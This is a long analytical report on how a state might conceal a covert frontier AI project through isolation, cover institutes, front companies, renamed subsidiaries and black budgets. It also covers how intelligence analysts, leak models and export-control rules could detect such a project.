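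Soviet planners tried to make the sites less visible. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked to move the first plutonium plant to the lakeside site that became Ozersk. The lake would remove the need for cooling towers, whose steam might reveal the plant. Kurchatov knew that pilots could use the lake as a landmark but pointed out that the area had many similar lakes.

Soviet publicity sometimes undermined this caution. The CIA article *Somewhere in Siberia* describes a Soviet film about a new atomic power station. Americans who saw the film at English-language showings described a plant that closely resembled the one a U-2 had photographed north of Tomsk in 1957, although the film could have shown a similar plant elsewhere.

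The CIA may have missed some facilities in ordinary cities. Bukharin says it is unclear whether the agency knew in the 1960s about weapons institutes and non-nuclear component factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and two other large cities. These facilities lacked the distinctive signs of a uranium plant.

Isolation hid what happened inside the buildings better than it hid the buildings themselves. Soviet engineers opened a pilot plant for gas centrifuges at Novouralsk in 1957 and finished a full industrial plant by 1964. Centrifuges enrich uranium with far less electricity than gaseous diffusion does. Yet in July 1964, US intelligence analysts judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. To protect the secret, the Soviet government stayed silent when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked in its program, patented a centrifuge design in the West.

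By 1965, US analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the diffusion plants, but they remained very uncertain about how efficiently the plants used it. Observers of AI have a similar problem. A data center's power supply limits how much hardware it can run but does not show how good the developer's algorithms are.

### Isolating an AI workforce

Reeves's method would also work poorly on a small AI cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, much less than his 150-megawatt margin of error at Novouralsk. A cluster that drew hundreds of megawatts would be much easier to find this way.

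AI researchers would be harder to isolate than Soviet physicists were. The Soviet Union could stop its scientists from leaving town, censor their letters and decide where they worked. Many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad and could find another employer quickly. Their papers, code and professional profiles are already public. Some governments still restrict specialists' travel, but a travel ban does not erase work that has already been published. If several hundred well-known researchers moved to a remote town and stopped answering messages, their colleagues would probably notice. A state could recruit students before they became known, but it would then lack much of the experience that makes senior researchers valuable.

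A covert AI project may not need a closed city. The Soviet nuclear cities were large partly because reactors and uranium plants needed many workers on site. A team the size of GPT-4's, which had 287 listed contributors, could fit into one office building and use a data center hundreds of miles away. The closer Soviet model is therefore the post-box institute, a laboratory with a dull name in a big city. US intelligence was also most likely to miss this kind of place.

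## Hiring through defense institutes and front companies

Even a laboratory with an inconspicuous name in a big city has to hire people, and few people can do frontier AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, or only thousands counting just the technical staff of frontier companies. An observer could track many of them individually by name.

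An ordinary hire leaves public traces. The employer's advertisement often lists the skills it wants, such as experience training models on thousands of chips. The new employee updates a LinkedIn profile and lists the new affiliation at conferences and on papers. A foreigner may need a visa, and the US Labor Department publishes employers' applications for many skilled foreign workers. One person's move means little, but if a dozen specialists in the same technique leave their jobs within a few months and none reappears publicly, an observer has reason to ask where they went.

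### Employers that exist only on paper

China's military universities have sometimes sent scientists abroad under another institution's name. In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Joske (2018) found that the PLA had sponsored more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007. Most seem to have been open about where they came from, but Joske identified two dozen new cases of scientists who hid their military affiliation, at least 17 of whom had gone to Australia.

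Some PLA researchers gave an out-of-date name for their employer. The program of a 2015 mapping conference in Australia listed nine speakers from the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping, which had become part of the PLA Information Engineering University in 1999. Others named institutes that apparently existed only on paper. Missile researchers from the Rocket Force Engineering University called their employer the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology. Staff of the Information Engineering University used the name Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which appears on more than 1,300 academic papers.

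A real civilian university can serve the same purpose. Yang Jian, who later became a member of New Zealand's parliament, had taught intelligence officers at a PLA language institute but named Luoyang University on his residency application. He told reporters that "the system asked me to use the partner university".

Several scientists also set up LinkedIn profiles that named their cover institutes as their employers. Anyone who checked would have found the usual signs of a civilian career.

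The scientists' own publications revealed their real employers. One Chinese journal listed an author's real military university in the Chinese text but the cover institute in the English abstract. Joske checked a sample of authors who claimed to be from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute and showed that nearly all worked at the Information Engineering University. The universities were also careless at some conferences, where one researcher used the cover name while a colleague openly named the military university.

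This evidence was public, but a host had to search in Chinese to find it. Hu Xiaoxiang wrote five papers on hypersonic vehicles at a Norwegian university, supported by a government grant for offshore wind research. All five listed the Xi'an institute as his affiliation. Norway expelled him in January 2015, and a court overturned the decision that September. Meanwhile, the website of the Rocket Force Engineering University's missile center reported that he had won a prize for his doctoral thesis, which a PLA general had supervised. Joske found no mention of the university or the Xi'an institute in press coverage of the case.

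Joske's method depends on people who publish. About half of the scientists went abroad for short visits of up to a year, and few of them left traces online. His two dozen cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many cover names went undetected.

A front company can also deceive the recruit. In March 2025, Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, described a network of supposed consulting and recruitment firms that advertised to recently dismissed US government employees. Their websites shared a server with a Chinese internet company, and reporters who tried to contact the firms found dead phone numbers and false addresses. The operators probably wanted information more than staff, and it is unclear whether they recruited anyone. These fronts were also crude, and one with a real office and paying customers would have passed the same checks.

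### A talent program goes quiet

For a decade until 2018, China recruited foreign-trained scientists through the well-publicized Thousand Talents Plan. When US investigators began looking into its participants, the Communist Party issued a gag order, according to CSET. Times Higher Education's *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties* cites a 2018 report in *Nature* that the plan had "gone underground".

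A Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2023), found that China had revived the Thousand Talents Plan under a new name and format. The main replacement, Qiming, offered home-purchase subsidies and typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Unlike the earlier plan, Qiming does not disclose who receives its awards, according to MyIndMakers' summary of the investigation, *China revives overseas talent recruitment program as US tightens curbs*.

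Reuters learned of the revival from three people who knew about it and from more than 500 government documents dated 2019 to 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that self-described recruiters had also advertised Qiming on LinkedIn and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

A national recruitment program is hard to keep secret, because officials need written rules before they can pay housing subsidies and recruiters have to approach strangers. Qiming seems to have hidden its recruits' names better than its own existence. Hiding the names still deprives observers of useful information, because a list would show which specialists have moved and what they know. A covert project that needed only thirty people could approach them one at a time without a program.

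### False names in Shenzhen

China's project to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a chipmaking tool that only ASML sells, hid recruits' identities even from their coworkers. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

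One veteran engineer received an identification card in a false name along with his signing bonus. At work, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employer told him to address them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there. The recruiters favored Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, since they had the knowledge but fewer professional ties. Retirement also gives a specialist an innocent reason to disappear from the industry.

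The project also reduced other traces. People familiar with China's recruitment said that some naturalized citizens of other countries received Chinese passports, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. Someone who enters on a Chinese passport needs no work visa. At Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort, employees on semiconductor teams often slept on site during the work week. Managers restricted phones on the more sensitive teams and kept the teams apart, so that few employees knew the scope of the work.

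Despite the secrecy, people talked to Reuters, which based its account of the laboratory mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. Other sources confirmed parts of the account, including the false identity cards. Two current ASML employees in the Netherlands also said that Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020, and any candidate who declines such an offer can later report it.

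The project also left some public traces. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, had joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. In March 2025, another state institute offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers on its website. These records showed that China was working hard on the technology, which its government had never hidden, but they did not reveal a prototype in Shenzhen. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Reuters did not report the machine until December, so the secrecy had hidden the project's progress for most of a year.

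A state can also keep its specialists from meeting foreigners. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, the press reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and held their passports.

Such limits protect secrets, but conference organizers notice when a regular speaker cancels, and colleagues abroad ask why. An observer can learn more from a narrow rule than from a broad one. Little can be inferred about any one company from advice to a whole industry, since a government may also fear that its experts will be arrested or hired away. A ban on a single team that has announced no sensitive work would be more suspicious. Instead of banning travel, the PLA has monitored its scientists abroad. Joske describes video calls with their superiors,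 party branches at foreign universities, and rules that provide for contact with their families. The PLA's newspaper claimed in 2013 that all the students its main technical university had sent abroad in recent years had returned on time.

### How likely is a leak?

Since insiders exposed the Shenzhen laboratory, it would help to know how likely a leak is for a project of a given size. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody does so in that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this number as the average yearly rate of fatal leaks and assumes that leaks strike independently. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is then

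L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. For the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, he used 30,000 people and six years. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, he used 6,700 people and 25 years. For bad forensic science at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and solved for p. PRISM gave the lowest value, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

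Over five years, the formula gives these probabilities of exposure:

| People who know | With the lowest p | With the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 287 (the contributors listed for GPT-4) | 0.6% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

The 44 percent figure is more an assumption than a finding. Grimes chose p so that 30,000 people would have a 50 percent chance of exposure after six years, which works out to 44 percent after five.

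The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed it out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes had applied the formula to groups that shrink over time, and his curves showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the yearly rate as it changes. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. The original probability peaked at 12 percent, while the corrected one climbs toward about 30 percent. The error does not affect the formula for a constant number of people, or the table above, which uses it.

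A more serious flaw is that Grimes could only use secrets that came out. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. If ten programs the size of PRISM each ran for six years and only one leaked, the chance of exposure after six years would be closer to 10 percent than 50, and the five-year estimate for 30,000 people would drop from 44 percent to about 8.

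Another of Hagen's objections implies that Grimes's p is too low. Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff as insiders, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, p would be about a hundred times higher. Grimes overcounted deliberately, to be generous to the secret-keepers. But his figure still isn't a safe lower limit, because the missing secrets could lower it.

The formula is still useful for seeing how the risk grows, but it should not be used to estimate the risk for a particular AI project. While the risk is small, L is roughly t × p × N, so doubling either the number of people or the number of years roughly doubles the risk.

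### Getting insiders to talk

Grimes gives everyone the same p, but an insider's willingness to talk depends on what they would lose by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. A worker who lives in a guarded compound and whose family is within the state's reach has a lot to lose.

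Scher suggests that governments try to change that balance by offering anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those whistleblowers have legal protection from retaliation, which a member of a secret state project would lack.

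Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year, since neither needs new technology. They caution that a reporting channel would have to withstand intense state surveillance. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. Stings could also make real recruitment harder, because a researcher who received a secret offer could not be sure who had made it.

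AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, observes that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work because they fear what AI could do. Some will care less about which country wins than about whether anyone develops the technology safely. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, expects human sources to become more valuable as AI fills other channels with disinformation.

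He also describes what will make them harder to use. Cameras and facial recognition can reveal a meeting between an officer and a source weeks afterward. A fabricator can use a language model to invent a plausible secret laboratory, complete with staff lists and documents. Officers without some training in AI may not recognize valuable information when they hear it.

An honest insider may not be believed either. Hagen points out that confessions and leaks often fail to convince anyone, partly because false ones are common. British analysts could compare Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat with years of their own evidence. They would have no such evidence for an AI project that nobody had suspected, and an insider might know only a small part of the project if managers had kept the teams apart.

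### Hiring fewer people

AI systems now do some research that once required more staff. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

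These figures measure shares of work, and neither company's staff has necessarily shrunk in proportion. But if automation let a covert project start with 1,500 people instead of 2,000, the five-year risk of a leak would fall from 4 percent to 3, using Grimes's lowest p. With 200 people, it would be about 0.4 percent. This reduction depends on never hiring the others, because a project that dismissed 500 researchers after two years would still have 500 people outside who knew about it and might hold a grievance.

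Automation would also weaken the other traces of hiring. A project that needs fewer senior specialists can leave the best-known ones in their current jobs, so fewer people disappear from conferences and author lists. It would still need technicians, guards and builders for its data center, but many of them would not need to know what the chips are for.

AI agents have no LinkedIn profiles, and Scher expects them to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, because anyone who has the model can copy it and smaller models run on consumer hardware. He adds that governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. Inspectors could monitor only the AI systems running on computers they already knew about.

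## Renamed organizations and multiplying subsidiaries

An organization can get a new identity lawfully by registering a company, whereas the engineers in Shenzhen needed false identity cards. The new name often defeats outsiders' checks. Exporters' compliance staff use software to compare a customer's name with government lists, and journalists search company registers and news archives by name. If the customer is a new company, these searches may find nothing, even though the same people work in the same building.

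A company's name can vary between records even when nobody is trying to hide it. The Chinese name of Inspur, a large server maker, is Langchao, which means "wave". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives eight other names for one Inspur subsidiary. A search for "Inspur" would miss at least three of them: IEIT Systems, Wave Electronic Information Industry and Chao Chao Electronic Information Industry. The subsidiary's addresses in Jinan include 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, which are apparently the same address translated three ways.

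The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company also applied to its branches in the same country, whatever their names. They did not apply to a subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, BIS acknowledged that listed companies could exploit this by creating new companies to deceive exporters.

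Adding a company to the Entity List also takes longer than registering a new one. A committee of officials from several departments needs specific facts that link the company to activities against US security or foreign policy interests, and then has to vote.

### From one listing to the next

After BIS lists an organization, business often continues through a related company until BIS lists that one too. In June 2019, BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese server maker, for building supercomputers used by the military. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded another server company, Nettrix, about six months after the listing, and that Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft had worked with Nettrix. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025 for providing manufacturing capacity to Sugon.

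BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but left out existing subsidiaries, so Inspur had unlisted companies without having to create new ones. AMD and Nvidia executives faced questions at the time about their dealings with Inspur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Two years later, BIS listed six subsidiaries, including the main server business, for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for government or military supercomputers.

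A false name can also help a supplier's own staff get around their compliance department. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015. The American company Cadence Design Systems still supplied it with chip-design software through fronts that included Central South CAD Center and Phytium, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. US prosecutors said that employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the customer's identity from compliance staff. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million.

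The evidence on Huawei, which BIS listed in May 2019, is less direct. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, had accused Huawei of secretly building a network of chip plants. According to Mobile World Live, the association said Huawei had registered the plants under other companies' names. Mobile World Live counted at least two existing plants and three under construction. Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* put the government funding at an estimated $30 billion. Some of the association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers and would benefit from tighter sanctions.

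According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, Huawei had acquired plants from two companies, JHICC and Qingdao Si'En, and was helping to build plants for two others, Pengxinwei and Pensun. SwaySure, a state-backed company, would supply Huawei with chips. JHICC and Pengxinwei were already on the Entity List. The South China Morning Post reported that the US government considered adding Si'En, SwaySure and Pensun in 2024. According to Reuters, it listed all three that December, when it also tightened its chipmaking controls.

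The reports continued after the listings. In May 2025, DIGITIMES cited South Korean media reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven companies and 11 plants. This is higher than the 2023 count, but the two counts come from different sources and may define control differently.

| Listed first | Date | Related name listed later | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | February 2015 | Central South CAD Center (as an alias) | June 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
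| National University of Defense Technology | February 2015 | Phytium | April 2021 | 6 years 2 months |
| Huawei | May 2019 | Si'En, SwaySure, Pensun | December 2024 | 5 years 7 months |
| Sugon | June 2019 | Nettrix | March 2025 | 5 years 9 months |
| Inspur Group | March 2023 | Six subsidiaries | March 2025 | 2 years |

These intervals measure how long BIS took to act, which can be longer than the companies' ties stayed hidden. For example, the press had linked Si'En, SwaySure and Pensun to Huawei about 16 months before BIS listed them. The table also omits any related companies that BIS has not found or has chosen not to list, so it cannot show how often a new name works.

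A company usually keeps what it bought before it was added to the Entity List. The House committee gives the example of a Shanghai chip plant that Huali Microelectronics was preparing for advanced production in 2026. The plant was not on the list, and the committee warned that the plant might have all the machines it needed by the time the United States and its allies agreed to restrict it.

### Counting to 50 percent

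BIS tried to solve this problem in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which it modeled on a Treasury Department sanctions rule. The rule automatically restricts any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, even if BIS has not identified that company.

To apply the rule, take each owner i of a company and let s be its share. Let R be 1 if that owner is listed or is itself restricted through its ownership, and 0 otherwise. The company is restricted if

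Σ sᵢRᵢ ≥ 50%

In a two-layer example from BIS, companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of company C and B owns 15 percent, so C is restricted because their combined stake is 50 percent. C owns 50 percent of company D, so D is restricted too. The rule counts C's whole stake in D because C is itself restricted, even though A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25 percent.

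Suppose A then sells 1 percent of C to an unlisted investor. The counted share falls to 49 percent, so C is no longer restricted. D is no longer restricted either, even if C owns all of it.

| Case | Counted share of C | C's stake in D | Economic stake of A and B in D | Is D restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's example | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| After A sells 1% of C | 49% | 50% | 24.5% | No |
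| Same, but C owns all of D | 49% | 100% | 49% | No |

The threshold can therefore exempt a company in which a listed entity has a 49 percent indirect stake while restricting one in which the stake is 25 percent. Treasury's version does the same. BIS kept the 50 percent threshold partly because exporters already knew how to apply it, but asked for comments on whether it should be lower.

The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that the rule also depends on ownership rather than control. A listed company could control another through board seats or management rights without triggering the rule. BIS treats a large minority stake or a shared director as a warning sign that requires further checks, but neither triggers restrictions automatically. The rule excludes US companies, even those that a listed company wholly owns.

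Two cases show how much this could leave out. When iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital, the beneficiaries were iFlytek executives, whose shares count as zero unless they are on a relevant list themselves. Huawei's reported help in building a plant would not count as ownership either. Chip industry historian Chris Miller told the sanctions-screening company Kharon that Huawei can fund start-ups and serve as their main customer. A start-up could get nearly all its income from Huawei even if Huawei owned only a small part of it.

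Exporters have to calculate ownership shares themselves, and they can be liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must determine the share, obtain a license or find an exception before shipping. The government's combined screening list would no longer be complete, because it would not name the affiliates.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, in a second Federal Register (2025) notice. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the rule is set to return in January unless BIS acts again. The National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining chip, since the original suspension was part of a deal in which China paused its own export controls on rare earth minerals.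 While the rule is suspended, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name.

### Controls that look for the parent

For advanced AI chips, BIS also considers where a buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that American firms need a license to sell such chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that the department had left this unclear for a year after it stopped enforcing an earlier rule. An unknown number of chips may have reached the subsidiaries in that time. The guidance let firms keep using chips they had bought without a license.

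In November 2026 BIS extended the headquarters test to rented computing. Its new rule requires a license to export advanced chips to a foreign data center that will provide a large amount of computing to companies with a parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The exporter is expected to keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers.

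Renaming a subsidiary is less likely to evade a headquarters test, because the parent stays where it was. But the test works only if someone identifies the parent, so a subsidiary that hides its owner well enough can still pass.

Congress could make the controls more durable. In April 2026 the House committee urged it to pass the STOP Shells Act, which would write restrictions on listed companies' subsidiaries into law. A president could not suspend a statute in trade talks as easily as BIS suspended its rule. The committee also supported the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of key chipmaking machines to all of China. A countrywide ban would apply regardless of a plant's name or owner, but it would also stop sales to harmless buyers.

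### American data centers under project names

Companies with no sanctions to evade also use unfamiliar names, for ordinary commercial reasons. A US data center developer often registers a separate company for a single site, gives the project a code name and asks local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Landowners may ask for more money if they know a large technology company is buying, and competitors could learn where that company plans to expand. Secrecy also gives local opponents less time to organize.

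In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center planned by a company called Sharka LLC. They revealed that Sharka belonged to Google only after approving the project, the Washington Post reported in 2019. Secrecy agreements like this seem to be common, at least in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found them in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he examined.

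This secrecy is hard to maintain because a data center needs approval from many offices. The developer has to apply for zoning changes, building permits and usually an air-quality permit for the backup generators. A utility that wants to build a power plant for the site may have to justify the cost to a state regulator. The utility can often withhold the customer's name from the public filing, but the filing may still reveal the location and the amount of power.

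Amazon has run data centers in Virginia through a subsidiary called Vadata, whose name appears on air permits for backup generators. Greenpeace used such permits in 2017 to estimate how much power Amazon's sites there could draw. Anyone who has connected a subsidiary to its parent can find the parent's other sites by looking for permits in the subsidiary's name. A developer can avoid this by using a new company for each site.

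Officials' paperwork can also reveal the customer. In Tucson, Arizona, the public knew one proposed data center only as Project Blue until July 2025, when the news site Arizona Luminaria reported that a 2023 county memo named Amazon Web Services.

An anonymous developer is weak evidence of a covert project, since many ordinary data centers start out with one. Their secrecy also tends to be temporary. Google needed to keep its name out of the Midlothian project only until the city approved it, whereas the sponsor of a covert project might need to hide its role for years.

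### Rejoining the names

Analysts connect an old name to a new one by looking for details that both organizations share. This is easiest when a company has only changed its name. Every company registered in China has an 18-character unified social credit code, which stays the same when the name changes. An analyst who recorded the code can follow the company through any number of names. A new subsidiary gets a new code, so the analyst needs another shared detail to connect it to its parent.

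A shared address can link companies with different names. BIS's 2025 additions to the Entity List include two Inspur companies in Hong Kong, one at "Flat B&C, 30/F., Tower A, Billion Centre" and the other at "Room B&C 30th Floor, Block A, Billion Center". Text-matching software might miss the match, but a person would see that they shared an office. The same document lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology on one floor of a Beijing building, in units B201D-1 and B201C-1.

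Hundreds of unrelated companies may use the address of one firm that handles their registration. BIS recognized this problem in the Affiliates Rule, under which a company does not become restricted merely because its parent is registered at an address on the Entity List.

Similar names can also suggest that companies are related. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the chip designer Sophgo after chips it ordered from TSMC had ended up in Huawei processors. It also listed several related companies, including Chengdu Suanfeng, Fujian Suanxin, Jiangsu Suanxin and Shanghai Suanhu. But "suan" means "compute", so many unrelated technology firms could use it too.

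People are often a better link because a company needs their experience. If a listed company and a new one share a director, or the listed company's former executives run the new one, the analyst has good reason to look further. Many people in China share the same full name, so a match between two registers may be a coincidence. Patents help because they name the inventors as well as the owner. If the names of five engineers used to appear together on a listed company's patents and now appear together on an unknown company's, they are probably the same people.

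An analyst can use telephone numbers and email addresses to find connections, much as the CIA officers did when they re-sorted the Moscow directory. Chinese companies give contact details in their annual reports to the regulator, and the analyst can search for other companies that gave the same details. A shared number may again belong to a registration agent, so it is stronger evidence of a connection if the companies also share a director or an unusual address.

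Most of this work depends on access to company registers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Chinese company databases, including Qichacha and Tianyancha, had restricted access from abroad. Analysts may still find old copies or stock exchange filings, or ask a colleague in China to search, but old copies do not show new companies. Without current shareholder records, an exporter may be unable to tell whether a stake is 49 or 50 percent. BIS cites limited access to accurate ownership data in some countries as a reason for extra checks.

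American registers have gaps too. Delaware, where many US companies register, does not require them to name their owners publicly. In March 2025 the Treasury Department also stopped requiring domestic companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Even a complete and open register can mislead if the shareholder it names secretly holds the shares for somebody else.

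## Black budgets and off-book financing

Someone has to pay for a company's chips, staff and electricity, even if the company hides its owner. A state can pay from a black budget, which is public money whose purpose, amount or recipient is classified. A firm can borrow through a separate company and keep the debt off its own balance sheet.

### How Congress funds secret programs

The US Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated, so Congress must vote to fund even secret programs. The intelligence committees list the sums for individual programs in a classified annex, which members of Congress can read in a secure room. The public sees little more than totals. *Senate Report 119-51*, from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, gives the overall request for the National Intelligence Program in its comments on the 2026 annex. That program funds the CIA,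 the National Security Agency (NSA) and other national agencies.

A 2007 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, the amount Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program. The Defense Department publishes a total for the separate Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires it to.

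The latest figures, in billions of dollars, come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*:

| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
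| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The military request for 2027 is about 62 percent above the 2026 appropriation. The department's only explanation is that the figure matches the secretary's strategic priorities.

Some secret money is budgeted under other agencies' names. The CIA Act of 1949 allows the agency to receive money that Congress appropriated to others, and the Air Force's budget has long included billions of dollars that it passes on to other agencies. Republican senators' defense bill for 2027 includes a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" within the open budget line for space launches, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $87.6 Billion Iran War Supplemental* (2026) found $95.5 million for the Iran war "and other classified purposes" in a request for the Energy Department. Both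 labels show that something is classified, but an observer has much less to go on when secret money is given an ordinary label.

The government can also reprogram money, which means shifting it from the purpose Congress approved to another. This is faster than waiting for a new appropriation. The executive branch has to notify the relevant committees, but can do so in secret for intelligence programs.

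### Three older secrets

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reports that at its peak the project took 0.4 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The War Department put the money under vague headings such as "Expediting Production", and for the first years almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. As the cost grew, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June. These leaders then got the money through Congress without explaining it to the other members.

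The budget headings worked well. Other members of Congress asked questions mainly because the plants were so big, with tens of thousands of workers on a construction site. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked in 1943 about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was part of an important secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Congressman Albert Engel asked about spending at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in 1945 the Army gave him and several colleagues a tour.

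The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, kept the cost of a new headquarters from some of its overseers. In August 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee revealed that the NRO was building the headquarters in northern Virginia for more than $300 million. The buildings were visible from the road, but officially they belonged to Rockwell, an aerospace company. Senators complained that the NRO had scattered the cost across its budget. A review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress but criticized how the NRO had presented the project.

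A year later, the press reported that the NRO had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds. By 1996, estimates had reached about $4 billion, and the heads of the CIA and the Defense Department had removed the NRO's director and his deputy. An agency with a reserve that large could buy a covert project's first chips without asking Congress for more money, so a flat budget does not rule out a new program.

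Outsiders got their best view of the US black budget in August 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of a 178-page budget summary leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Of the $52.6 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program that year, $14.7 billion was for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office. The leak revealed that the CIA's share was much larger than many outsiders had assumed, which they could not have learned from the totals published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

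The leaked files also described individual research programs. In January 2014 the Post reported that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer that could break codes, as part of a research program costing $79.7 million. That was about 0.15 percent of the year's request, so nobody could have inferred it from the total.

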